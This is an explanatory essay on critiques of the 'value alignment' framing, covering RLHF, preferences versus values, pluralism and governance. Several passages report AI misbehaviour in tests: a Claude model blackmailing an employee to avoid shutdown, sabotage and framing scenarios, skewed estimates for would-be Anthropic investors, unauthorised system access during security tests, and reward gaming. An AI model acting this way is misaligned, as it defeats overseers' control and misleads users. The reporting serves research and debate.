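# Critiques of the value alignment framing from AI ethics and sociotechnical scholars

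## What the value alignment framing says, and who objects to it

Value alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system act in accordance with human values. Many AI researchers frame this as the main problem of AI safety, and some as the main problem of AI ethics as a whole. Scholars who study AI ethics and the role of technology in society, along with some computer scientists and philosophers, object to this value alignment framing. They also want AI systems that treat people well, but they doubt that "aligning AI with human values" is a good description of how to get them.

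The worry goes back to the early days of computing. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes him alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned in 2019 against giving machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". The phrase "AI alignment" is newer. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates it to about 2016, when it was used in research on controlling very advanced future systems. Companies and academics adopted it over the following years, and it now covers problems ranging from a chatbot's factual errors to the survival of humanity.

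### Instructions, intentions, preferences and values

Suppose a woman tells a shopping program to order the same groceries as last week, when her order included a birthday cake. If the program follows her instruction literally, it will order a second cake, but she intended to get only her ordinary weekly shop. Her preferences, meaning how she ranks one option against another, are different again. Her past orders always rank the cheapest eggs, from caged hens, above free-range ones. Yet she thinks it is wrong to keep hens in cages, and would say so if asked. A program that learned only from her purchases would miss this value.

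In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, lists six things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and well informed, their objective interests, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do by the standards of an individual or a society.

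Gabriel finds problems with each. An AI that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for but not what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Researchers trained a program to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions can be mistaken or malicious. Behaviour is a poor guide because people choose things that harm them, want to control how others live, and learn to expect little when they have had little. Better information does not solve the problem, since a fully informed person may still want to hurt a neighbour. Interests come closer, but theft may be in a person's interest without being permissible. Gabriel favours values, or principles that express them, and concedes that this raises the questions of which values and who picks them.

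Social scientists would divide the last category further. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, distinguish values (abstract priorities such as equality) from norms (expectations about conduct in a particular setting, such as disclosing one's sources) and moral judgements (such as "lying is wrong"). Alignment researchers often do not distinguish between the three.

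### The technical part and the normative part

Gabriel also divides the alignment problem in two. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably acts on them. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, to encode.

In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a problem that belongs wholly to the technical part. A programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he set up a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper. The robot started driving backwards. The programmer's goal was clear, but he had failed to write it down. The normative part would arise if the woman with the groceries shared a kitchen with a man who cares only about the bill, because better engineering could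 not settle which eggs the program should buy.

Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can finish the technical part first and load in whatever values society chooses later, because the choice of method may already favour some values over others. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This closely resembles utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. It fits less easily with a moral rule that forbids certain treatment of a person however large the benefit to others.

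Engineers also cannot avoid normative questions by having a machine learn values from what people do. Somebody still has to decide whose behaviour to include in the data, and whether to exclude sociopaths. And as Gabriel points out, facts about what people do cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do.

Some alignment researchers deliberately leave most of this out. Their goal is intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operator intends, whatever that is. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, described it in roughly those words on the podcast AXRP (2021). The system only has to try, so a shopping program that buys oranges because it is wrong about what its owner likes is still intent aligned. So is a program that tries to do what a swindler intends. Researchers who pursue this narrower goal don't need a complete theory of human values,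 so an objection to "human values" as a target may not apply to them. An objection about whose wishes the system serves still applies, because an operator is usually one person or one company.

Jha and colleagues find that researchers now use "AI alignment" for at least three different ideals. The first is that a system reliably does the tasks its developers or users set. The second is that its use in society does not create or worsen harmful trends. The third is that a powerful future system does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. These ideals can conflict. For example, reducing a model's tendency to make up facts is welcome to anyone worried about misinformation, but a researcher who fears an AI takeover may worry that the more competent system is better able to deceive its overseers. Much of the dispute over alignment is between people who have different ideals in mind.

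### How preferences came to stand in for values

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that critics of value alignment most often have in mind, trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model trained to continue text, and fine-tune it on sample answers until it responds to questions instead of merely continuing them. People then compare several of its answers to the same prompt and mark which they like better. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts the raters' choices by giving any new answer a single score. Finally, the first model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

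In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers said they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves, rather than with broader "human values". In a preliminary check, raters who had supplied no training data liked the results about as much, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned the original raters' quirks.

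Such a comparison records which answer a rater picked, but not why. Lambert treats the reward model's score as at best a proxy for what developers want, and warns that a model can go wrong when training optimizes that score too hard. He also says RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. Newer methods reward a model for answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics. Critics who equate alignment with RLHF are therefore describing only part of what companies now do.

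Research on value alignment often treats preferences as values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample was drawn from papers that cite four influential works on training with human feedback, so preferences were bound to dominate it. The 79% figure is also uncertain, because the annotators agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defined value at all.

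Two other reviews support the same conclusion, however. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 172 papers. An attempt to define the term was one of the screening criteria, yet the definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Dönmez and Falenska labelled the behaviour that each of 281 papers on language technology aimed to produce, and the most common label was "underspecified".

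### The critics

Much of the criticism comes from people who take a sociotechnical view, which means they treat a technology and the people, institutions and incentives around it as one system, and judge whether that whole system is safe and fair. For example, if software recommends whether to release a prisoner on parole, an engineer might test how accurately it predicts reoffending. A sociotechnical analyst would also look at the police records behind the predictions, how far the parole board relies on the score, what the vendor gains from the contract, and whether the prisoner can challenge the result.

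Many of these scholars belong to the community around the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Gabriel and Ghazavi connect the growth of this community with findings about biased software: facial analysis programs that performed poorly for women and non-white people, parole recommendations skewed by race, and language programs that tied jobs to gender stereotypes. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the community's intellectual roots to work on algorithmic fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Alignment research grew out of mid-century problems of control and a community worried about human extinction. The two groups have had fairly little contact, which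 explains some of the bad feeling between them.

Five critics matter most here, and they come from different disciplines.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and professor at the Santa Fe Institute (not the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell), questions in her column whether anyone can insert values into a machine as though they were separate from its intelligence. In a 2023 editorial, Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics and politics of AI, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science official, called for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety. Nelson has also argued for going beyond "thin" alignment, which only encodes values in a system, to "thick" alignment, which means working out with the people affected what the system should do in its social setting.

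Roel Dobbe comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in whole organisations as well as in faulty parts. Smart and colleagues draw on his work when they argue that harms from AI often result from ordinary decisions about design and release, not from mysterious behaviour that emerges from the model. Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, took the argument to the FAccT conference in June 2026 with *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, which treats alignment as a question of governance. LaCroix (2026) borrows the term "principal" from economics for a person or group on whose behalf, or in whose interest, an AI system ought to act. In his account, principals may include people who never use a system but are affected by it.

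These critics hold different views of alignment. LaCroix presents his account as a complement to technical work, including RLHF, and Nelson wants to broaden alignment rather than end it. Smart and colleagues, however, cite the philosopher Marcus Arvan, who rejects the whole project as a "potentially dangerous fantasy". Some of the criticism also comes from inside AI companies. Smart and colleagues include researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, and Gabriel was at DeepMind when he insisted that engineers could not answer the normative question alone. Bristow and colleagues call the usual picture of two warring camps a caricature, because neither supposed camp trusts technology companies to regulate themselves and both support many of the same policies.

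### The three objections

The criticisms come down to three:

1. "Human values" does not name a definite target that engineers could aim at.
2. Talk of aligning AI with "human values" hides a political choice about whose values count and who gets to decide.
3. The framing puts an engineering fix ahead of governance, that is, ahead of the laws, institutions and procedures that decide how people build, use, check and contest AI.

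A person can accept one of these objections without the others. Someone might think human values are definite and still object to a handful of companies interpreting them.

The three objections are separate from any claim that AI is harmless, which concerns how likely various disasters are. Bristow and colleagues list disagreement over the likelihood of uncontrollable AI separately from differences in values, priorities and academic culture. Somebody who expects humans to lose control of machines within a few years could hold all three objections, and might think the third especially urgent. Smart and colleagues argue that their criticism stands whatever one believes about extinction, because companies already use the phrase "value alignment" to sell products. Their example is the European Parliament, which gives access to its archives through Anthropic's models. By their account, it chose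 those models because the company claimed that its training method is value-aligned, which nobody independent had evaluated.

Mitchell is the partial exception. Her doubts about inserting goals into a machine are also a reason to doubt the best-known story of AI catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system told to make paper clips uses up the world's resources. But in her column she also names dangers that don't require superintelligence, including job loss, bias, invasions of privacy and misinformation.

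## Is "human values" a definite target?

In a December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell makes three arguments against treating "human values" as something engineers can simply aim at. First, people act against their values, change them and disagree about them. Second, ethical concepts depend on context, so a machine needs humanlike concepts before anyone can teach it ethics. Third, intelligence may not be separable from goals, in which case nobody could insert values into a machine that was already intelligent. After four years of progress in AI, some of these arguments have held up better than others.

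### People contradict themselves and each other

Mitchell was writing about inverse reinforcement learning, which many alignment researchers then considered the most promising technique. The programmer lets a machine observe what people do and infer what they want, instead of giving it an objective. Mitchell points out that people are often irrational and behave in ways that contradict their values. Those values also shift over a lifetime and from one generation to the next, and it is unclear whose values the machine should learn.

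The woman who buys eggs from caged hens although she thinks the cages are wrong must have values, or her purchases could not contradict them. Those values are a target, and a programmer could learn more about them by asking her. If she changes her mind next year, the target will have moved and the developers will have to update the system, but that is hardly a reason to think there was no target.

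Disagreement is a more serious problem. If her neighbour sees nothing wrong with cages, there are two targets, and further questioning will not turn them into one. Mitchell makes this point in a single sentence, but it has held up better than the rest of the argument.

### Ethical concepts depend on context

Mitchell uses truthfulness as an example. People surely want AI systems to be truthful, but they also sometimes want an assistant to withhold information to protect somebody's privacy, avoid an insult or keep a person safe. Nobody could list all such occasions in advance.

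Mitchell was replying to Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book about alignment. Researchers had taught robots to do backflips by showing people short clips of a robot's attempts and asking which looked best. Christian thought it wasn't much of a stretch to replace "backflip" with "kindness". Mitchell thought he underestimated the challenge, because a machine would first have to grasp humanlike concepts, which she called AI's most important open problem.

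Christian has so far been more right in this exchange about whether models can understand human values. The backflip method is essentially the RLHF that companies later used for chatbots, and models now handle everyday ethical concepts far better than they did in 2022. In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that developers start by training a model on a vast amount of human writing, so it needs some grasp of "honesty" and "harmlessness" well before anyone tries to make it honest or harmless.

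Carlsmith adds that a system can know what these concepts mean without being motivated by them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the fictional dilemmas Anthropic uses to test its Claude models. In one, a model learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. One model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical gray area, and blackmailed Kyle anyway because being shut down would stop it from pursuing its assigned goal.

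There are similar gaps in truthfulness. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview, describes a test in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who said they might invest in Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI. It is hard to attribute this to a failure to understand the concept of truth.

The problem also arises outside fiction. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests that Anthropic had deliberately run without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the company's own operational security and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Mitchell's view that humanlike concepts are an essential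 first step still seems right, but a model can acquire those concepts without going any further.

### Can anyone insert values into a machine?

Mitchell's most ambitious argument is against the orthogonality thesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the alignment problem widely known. Bostrom claims that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). He adds that an intelligent agent will tend to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its goal is, which is what goes wrong in the paper clip story.

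Mitchell replies that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports this picture of intelligence. In humans, at least, intelligence is closely tied to goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture. She doubts that people could easily insert goals into a generally intelligent machine, and thinks it much more likely that the machine would develop them through its own social and cultural upbringing.

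This doesn't refute Bostrom, because his thesis is about which agents are possible and her evidence is about one species. The fact that every bird flies with feathers doesn't show that aeroplanes are impossible. Even the human evidence is mixed, since clever people pursue very different ends.

Mitchell's argument is stronger as a claim about what is likely. The paper clip story needs more than the bare possibility of a brilliant machine with a stupid goal, and if goals have to develop, nobody will produce such a machine just by typing the goal in. But typing in "kindness" won't produce a kind machine either, so if Mitchell is right, alignment is still just as necessary and is harder than its proponents think.

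Recent experiments provide some evidence on how values get into a model. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with older models, including Claude Sonnet 4. In three fictional tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a very similar temptation and declined only reduced the rate to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

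In the researchers' best training data, a person rather than the AI faced a difficult situation and asked for advice. The AI answered in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, the rate went back up to 19%.

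Another drawback of the examples that resembled the test was that they improved the test score without improving results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These results partly support Mitchell. A list of approved behaviours did not amount to a value. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct belonged partly to a character it was playing. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Current models also do not much resemble the blank machine, waiting to be given goals, that Mitchell thought alignment researchers had in mind. In its account of a "persona selection model", Anthropic argues that AI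 assistants seem to behave like humans without developers having to instil this.

But the developers did change the model's conduct with a small dataset, long after it had become capable and without anything like a childhood. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that models given identical final alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had trained on earlier. So a model's history matters, as Mitchell expected. The developers also chose that history and could have chosen another, which is closer to Bostrom's view.

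The evidence does not show that the problem is nearly solved. Lindsey (2026), writing on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI also warns that models that appear aligned in training and internal tests may not be robustly aligned in use. Kutasov and colleagues tested a handful of scenarios on one company's models, and they say that a score of zero does not guarantee safety.

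Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, would go much further in Mitchell's direction. They compare the current practice of building capabilities first and adding values afterwards to putting lipstick on a pig. They propose rewriting the training text so that values are present from the first token. The rewritten text would present *Moby Dick* as a book that "I" am reading today, and would teach forestry through a kind grandfather who also teaches stewardship. Simple definitions of honesty would come early, and hard dilemmas in journalism or medicine much later. They hope this would make knowledge and values hard to separate.

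Aydin and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody knows whether their proposal would work. They also concede a good deal to Bostrom, because values would not need to be bound to intelligence if the two were already inseparable. The proposal does not make the target more definite either. Developers would have to commit to a set of values at the start, and Aydin and colleagues suggest that an existing model should do the rewriting. The new model would inherit whatever values the old one had picked up from the methods they criticize.

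### How human-like do safe motives have to be?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a safe AI needs something like human values. Carlsmith questions this in a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange, inhuman drives, and that this will be catastrophic once the systems are powerful. Carlsmith sees an older worry behind their argument, that an AI's values must be exactly right because extreme optimization of slightly wrong values leads to a worthless world.

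Carlsmith accepts the worry for an AI that pursues its own long-term goals and takes no correction, but he doesn't think people should build one. He would rather have systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. He thinks such a system mainly needs a strong aversion to certain actions, and this aversion need not work like a human conscience. He compares it to image recognition software, which can misread a doctored picture that would not fool a person and still be reliable enough to use.

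If he is right, the target shrinks from the whole of human values to something closer to obedience and a few prohibitions. Context is still a problem, though. Carlsmith discusses the fear that a system with an ambitious goal and an aversion to lying will find an equally harmful route that doesn't count as a lie. A concept with unclear boundaries, like Mitchell's truthfulness, leaves much room for this. Carlsmith also grants that strange motives make a system's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in machines smarter than people.

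### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not describe what alignment is aiming at. They picked these from 576 papers published between 2016 and 2024, leaving out any that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. The table gives some of the results, with the share of cases in which annotators agreed and the mean kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

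| What the papers did | Share of papers | Agreement | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defined nor described values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Named no group whose values the AI should follow | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Used utility maximization | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Treated values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

If two annotators each answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers, they would agree on the question about definitions about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²), so 75% agreement is only modestly better than chance. The figure on static values is very weak evidence.

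The finding about preferences is firmer, though a sample centred on RLHF makes it more likely. Such a sample also favours utility maximization, which treats a person's values as a single quantity to make as large as possible and which Smart and colleagues acknowledge is built into RLHF. Their sample also stops in 2024, so it misses later work such as *Teaching Claude Why*, which starts from written principles instead of raters' choices.

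Some of the silence is deliberate. Burns and colleagues (2023), whose paper is in the sample, wrote "No need to solve human values". They assumed that researchers could align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling the philosophical questions. That position is reasonable for people worried about catastrophe, but less so for somebody who advertises a product as aligned with human values.

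The 91% figure is perhaps the most awkward result for the field, since researchers can say whose values they mean without doing any philosophy. Smart and colleagues also cite Kirk and colleagues (2023), who call "alignment" an empty signifier, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues (2024), who find the goal of "harmlessness" vague and inconsistent.

### Why a preference is not a value

A defender of current methods could answer that preferences are the definition. People choose, the choices are data, and nobody needs a theory of value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach "preferentist" and identify three assumptions behind it:

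1. Preferences represent human values adequately.
2. Human rationality consists in satisfying one's preferences as far as possible.
3. AI systems should conform to the preferences of one or more people, and will then behave safely and in accordance with human values.

They challenge all three. They argue against the first that a ranking leaves out much of what a value means. Suppose two raters both prefer answer A to answer B, one because A is kinder and the other because it is shorter. The reward model receives the same data from both, with no indication that they will disagree when a kind answer has to be long.

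A single score also assumes that all values fit on one scale. Someone who has to choose between a career and caring for a sick parent may not think that either is better or that the two are exactly equal. A reward model will still give each option a number. As for the second assumption, rational choice theory requires preferences to be consistent but not to be acceptable, so a sadist with consistent preferences meets its standard.

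One reply is to collect more and better preferences. With enough comparisons between long kind answers and short unkind ones, developers could tell the two raters apart. Economists have also proposed excluding choices influenced by addiction, or correcting preferences for bias. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that each of these repairs brings in an outside judgement. Somebody has to decide what counts as addiction, and why a choice influenced by it doesn't express what the person values.

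The experiments of Kutasov and colleagues offer the critics some indirect support. Examples of the right choice helped much less than examples that also gave the reasons, which a preference leaves out. But the researchers weren't comparing preferences with values, and Anthropic had chosen the reasons they used. Writing values down doesn't settle what they are either. *Full-Stack Alignment* also criticises free text, because it doesn't commit its writers to any particular account of what a value is.

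In place of the third assumption, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. A shopping program would need to respect its owner's budget, report prices honestly and refuse bribes from egg producers, but it would not need to know what she thinks about the good life. These standards are a more definite target than human values, and they are easier to defend than a target based on her past purchases. The proposal works less well for a general-purpose assistant, whose role covers almost everything people do, and it depends on an agreement that nobody has yet reached.

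### Values that everyone shares

LaCroix argues that aiming AI systems at the values all humans share leads to a dilemma. If "human values" means the specific things that every person wants, the list is effectively empty, because people want conflicting things. If it means abstractions such as justice, fairness and welfare, nearly everyone endorses them, but they are too coarse to determine what a system should do. The woman with the eggs and her neighbour may both believe in fairness, but that doesn't settle which box the shopping program should buy.

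The argument is a good one against any complete set of shared values, but it doesn't rule out individual rules that are both widely shared and specific. Almost nobody wants a machine to blackmail them, and "do not blackmail people" is specific enough to train and test. Carlsmith's prohibitions on rogue behaviour are of the same kind. A short list of such rules would leave most everyday questions open, including the one about eggs, but it might cover a good part of what people fear from AI.

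People can also act together when they disagree, by voting, bargaining or leaving each other alone. LaCroix acknowledges this and discusses systems that keep the judgements of several evaluators separate instead of averaging them. But a majority vote and a system of individual rights often give different answers, so somebody has to choose the procedure, and shared values don't determine which one.

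The dilemma is also less severe for systems with narrower jobs. LaCroix's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists can state its objective precisely, and few people have conflicting interests in the answer, while a chatbot for everyone is at the other extreme.

Intent alignment seems to avoid the dilemma because it aims only at what the operator means, which doesn't require values that everyone shares. Mitchell's Quanta Magazine column opens with a modest version, a command called DWIM ("Do What I Mean") on an old Symbolics computer. If she typed something that produced an error, DWIM tried to work out what she had intended, and it succeeded surprisingly often.

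But operators often give instructions in ethical terms. A shop might tell its chatbot to be honest with customers but tactful. The chatbot then has to distinguish tact from deceit, in cases the shop's managers may never have considered or may disagree about. In such cases the managers have no definite intention for the chatbot to align with, and the same problems of context and disagreement arise on a smaller scale.

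LaCroix argues that alignment is always relative to a principal, even when the intention is clear, so the same system may be well aligned for one person and badly aligned for another. A program that screens tenants exactly as the landlord intends is intent aligned, even if the applicants it rejects object to the criteria.

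## Whose values count, and who decides?

The applicants whom the landlord's program turns away have a complaint that better engineering would not answer. The program does what somebody wants, but not what they want. Critics of the value alignment framing turn this complaint into a general argument:

1. People disagree about values, and more information would not end all their disagreements.
2. Any system that acts has to come down on one side of some of these disagreements.
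3. The people who build the system choose, deliberately or not, how it does so.
4. Describing the result as aligned with "human values" makes their choice look neutral.

The first three steps are hard to deny. A shopping program has to choose which box of eggs to buy. Even if it asks its owner every time, somebody has decided that owners get a say and neighbours don't. The fourth step, a claim about the effect of a phrase, is more open to dispute.

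### "Alignment" as an empty signifier

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) explains the effect with a term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier is a word with no fixed meaning that people with different aims can all support. "Change" is an example when used as a campaign slogan, because voters who want opposite changes can all back it. Laclau thought such words also help keep dominant groups in power, because a group can give the word its own meaning and present that meaning as everybody's.

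Almost nobody objects to AI that is "aligned with human values", but the phrase is too vague to train a model on. Developers need to write instructions for raters and find raters to follow them. Kirk and colleagues say that asking which values to use then becomes asking whose values to use. They sort the developers' options by two decisions. The first is whether raters judge answers on a broad dimension (which answer is better?) or a specific one (which is more honest?). The second is whether the developer defines the terms, which they call prescriptive, or each rater does, which they call descriptive.

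| | Prescriptive definitions | Descriptive definitions |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad dimensions** | Raters pick the best summary, following guidelines on what makes a summary good | Internet users say which of two chatbots gave the better answer |
| **Specific dimensions** | OpenAI's reviewers follow detailed rules on political bias and controversy | Raters judge "helpful" and "harmless" as they see fit |

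Researchers who use prescriptive definitions count disagreement between raters as error, while those who use descriptive ones count it as information and may want to study it. Kirk and colleagues don't recommend any of the four combinations, but they warn that the descriptive approach is less democratic than it looks. A company that writes detailed rules is at least visibly in charge. If it leaves the definitions open, a few American contractors may supply them for the rest of the world, and this influence could be more dangerous because it is disguised.

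The paper makes a good case that the word is vague. Smart and colleagues' finding supports this: 91% of papers name no group whose values the AI should follow. Laclau's theory adds the claim that the vagueness keeps some people in power, but the paper offers less evidence for that.

### How a 60% majority can get 98% of the answers

RLHF can settle a disagreement without anybody noticing that they have made a choice. Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about caged hens, and 60% prefer answer A while 40% prefer answer B. A standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a gap in scores into a probability:

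P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score.

This matches the raters' choices when d = ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The developers then train the language model to score highly, minus a penalty for departing from the model they started with. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best trade-off between score and penalty gives:

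new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(d/β).

With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of answer A by 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that began by giving each answer half the time now gives A about 98% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the weak penalty and on the size of the majority. With β at 1, the model would give A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With a 51–49 split, it would give A only about 60% of the time even with β at 0.1. The starting point matters less, since a model that initially gave B nine times in ten would still give A more than 86% of the time after training. The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model fits the raters perfectly and that training finds the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the 98% figure does not predict how any product would behave.

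The other important assumption is that raters can be pooled. The formula treats them all as noisy observers of a single ranking, so it cannot distinguish 40% who hold a different view from 40% who clicked carelessly. Kazeev and Phan (2026) likewise say in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that standard RLHF largely treats disagreement as noise to average away.

Amplifying a majority is sometimes right. If 60% of raters preferred the correct answer to a sum, a model that gave that answer 98% of the time would still be wrong too often. But the question about hens is one of value, and an engineer who set β to stop the model exploiting flaws in the reward model has also decided how often people hear the minority's answer.

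### Thick alignment

Alondra Nelson proposes bringing the people affected into decisions about whose values count. She set out the idea in a lecture at Oxford in October 2023, which the Institute for Ethics in AI reports in its *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*. She contrasts thin alignment, which only encodes values in a system, with thick alignment. The distinction comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, for whom a thin description of a culture records what people do and a thick one also captures what their actions mean to them.

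Nelson defines thick alignment as a family of sociotechnical approaches that describe an AI system in context, including its uses, the incentives behind it and the power it gives people. In her definition, these approaches "both reflect and constitute human values". On this view, a society is still negotiating what it wants from the technology, so engineers have no finished set of values to encode.

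In the podcast interview *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), Nelson gives the example of companion chatbots. They had probably been through minimal safety testing, and they gave fairly reliable outputs for most inputs. But people turned to them for therapy and company, and some young people became so attached that the relationship ended in self-harm or suicide. Nelson thinks a thick approach would have anticipated these uses.

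She doesn't claim that it would have prevented every death. Her model is the research on ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project. That work did not stop a Chinese researcher from editing human genes, but the international community condemned him almost immediately because it had already discussed the issue for years. People are still arguing about whether to blame the chatbot or the child.

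The example is less clearly about values than Nelson suggests. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should encourage suicide, and a company could have checked for that with more thorough thin testing. Her approach is more useful on the question of whether companies should sell artificial companions to teenagers at all, because people disagree about that.

Nelson has also tried running such a process. At the White House she led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles published in 2022. Her team began with an article in *Wired* that gave the public an email address to write to, but received fewer emails than they expected. They held online workshops on topics such as privacy and health care. Each member also kept two hours free every Tuesday to talk to anybody who asked, including rabbis and high school students. After almost a year they had a draft, which said, among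 other things, that AI systems should be safe and effective, that people should know when AI is used in an important decision about them, and that they should have some recourse if they disagree with the outcome.

This was a much wider consultation than White House science policy usually gets. But most participants volunteered, and officials decided what to keep. Nelson herself says the document contained nothing new to AI policy. Few people would object to "safe and effective systems", so we can learn little from the exercise about how thick alignment would work when the people affected want opposite things.

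### Does the framing serve AI companies?

Some critics think the neutral language is convenient for the companies that use it. Jessica Dai, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, argued this in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Reboot. She asks who the "we" is that wants aligned AI, and answers that for now it is private companies with products to sell. She finds RLHF almost perfectly suited to improving a product, and compares it to the focus groups that marketers have always used. A company can easily train a chatbot on a rough average of what people find "helpful, harmless and honest". Handling disagreement about those words would be harder, and the company's customers may not ask for it. Dai also notes that Anthropic used the same three words to market Claude.

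Dai doesn't want companies to stop this research, and she concedes that the three values are reasonable for a chatbot. Her evidence is mainly that commercial and ethical aims coincide suspiciously well. That is a reason to check the companies' claims, but it doesn't show that the methods fail, because a method can serve commercial aims and still work.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a harsher accusation in a 2024 paper. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any task, to twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings with technology. They use the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven related ideologies, including effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant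 future. They say that presenting AGI as a safety problem lets companies call themselves "AI safety" organisations while they build unsafe products, centralise power and avoid accountability.

The history can't settle whether the charge is true, because an idea with disreputable origins may still be correct. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views. Their practical argument, which does not depend on the history, is that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so they recommend building systems with a defined purpose.

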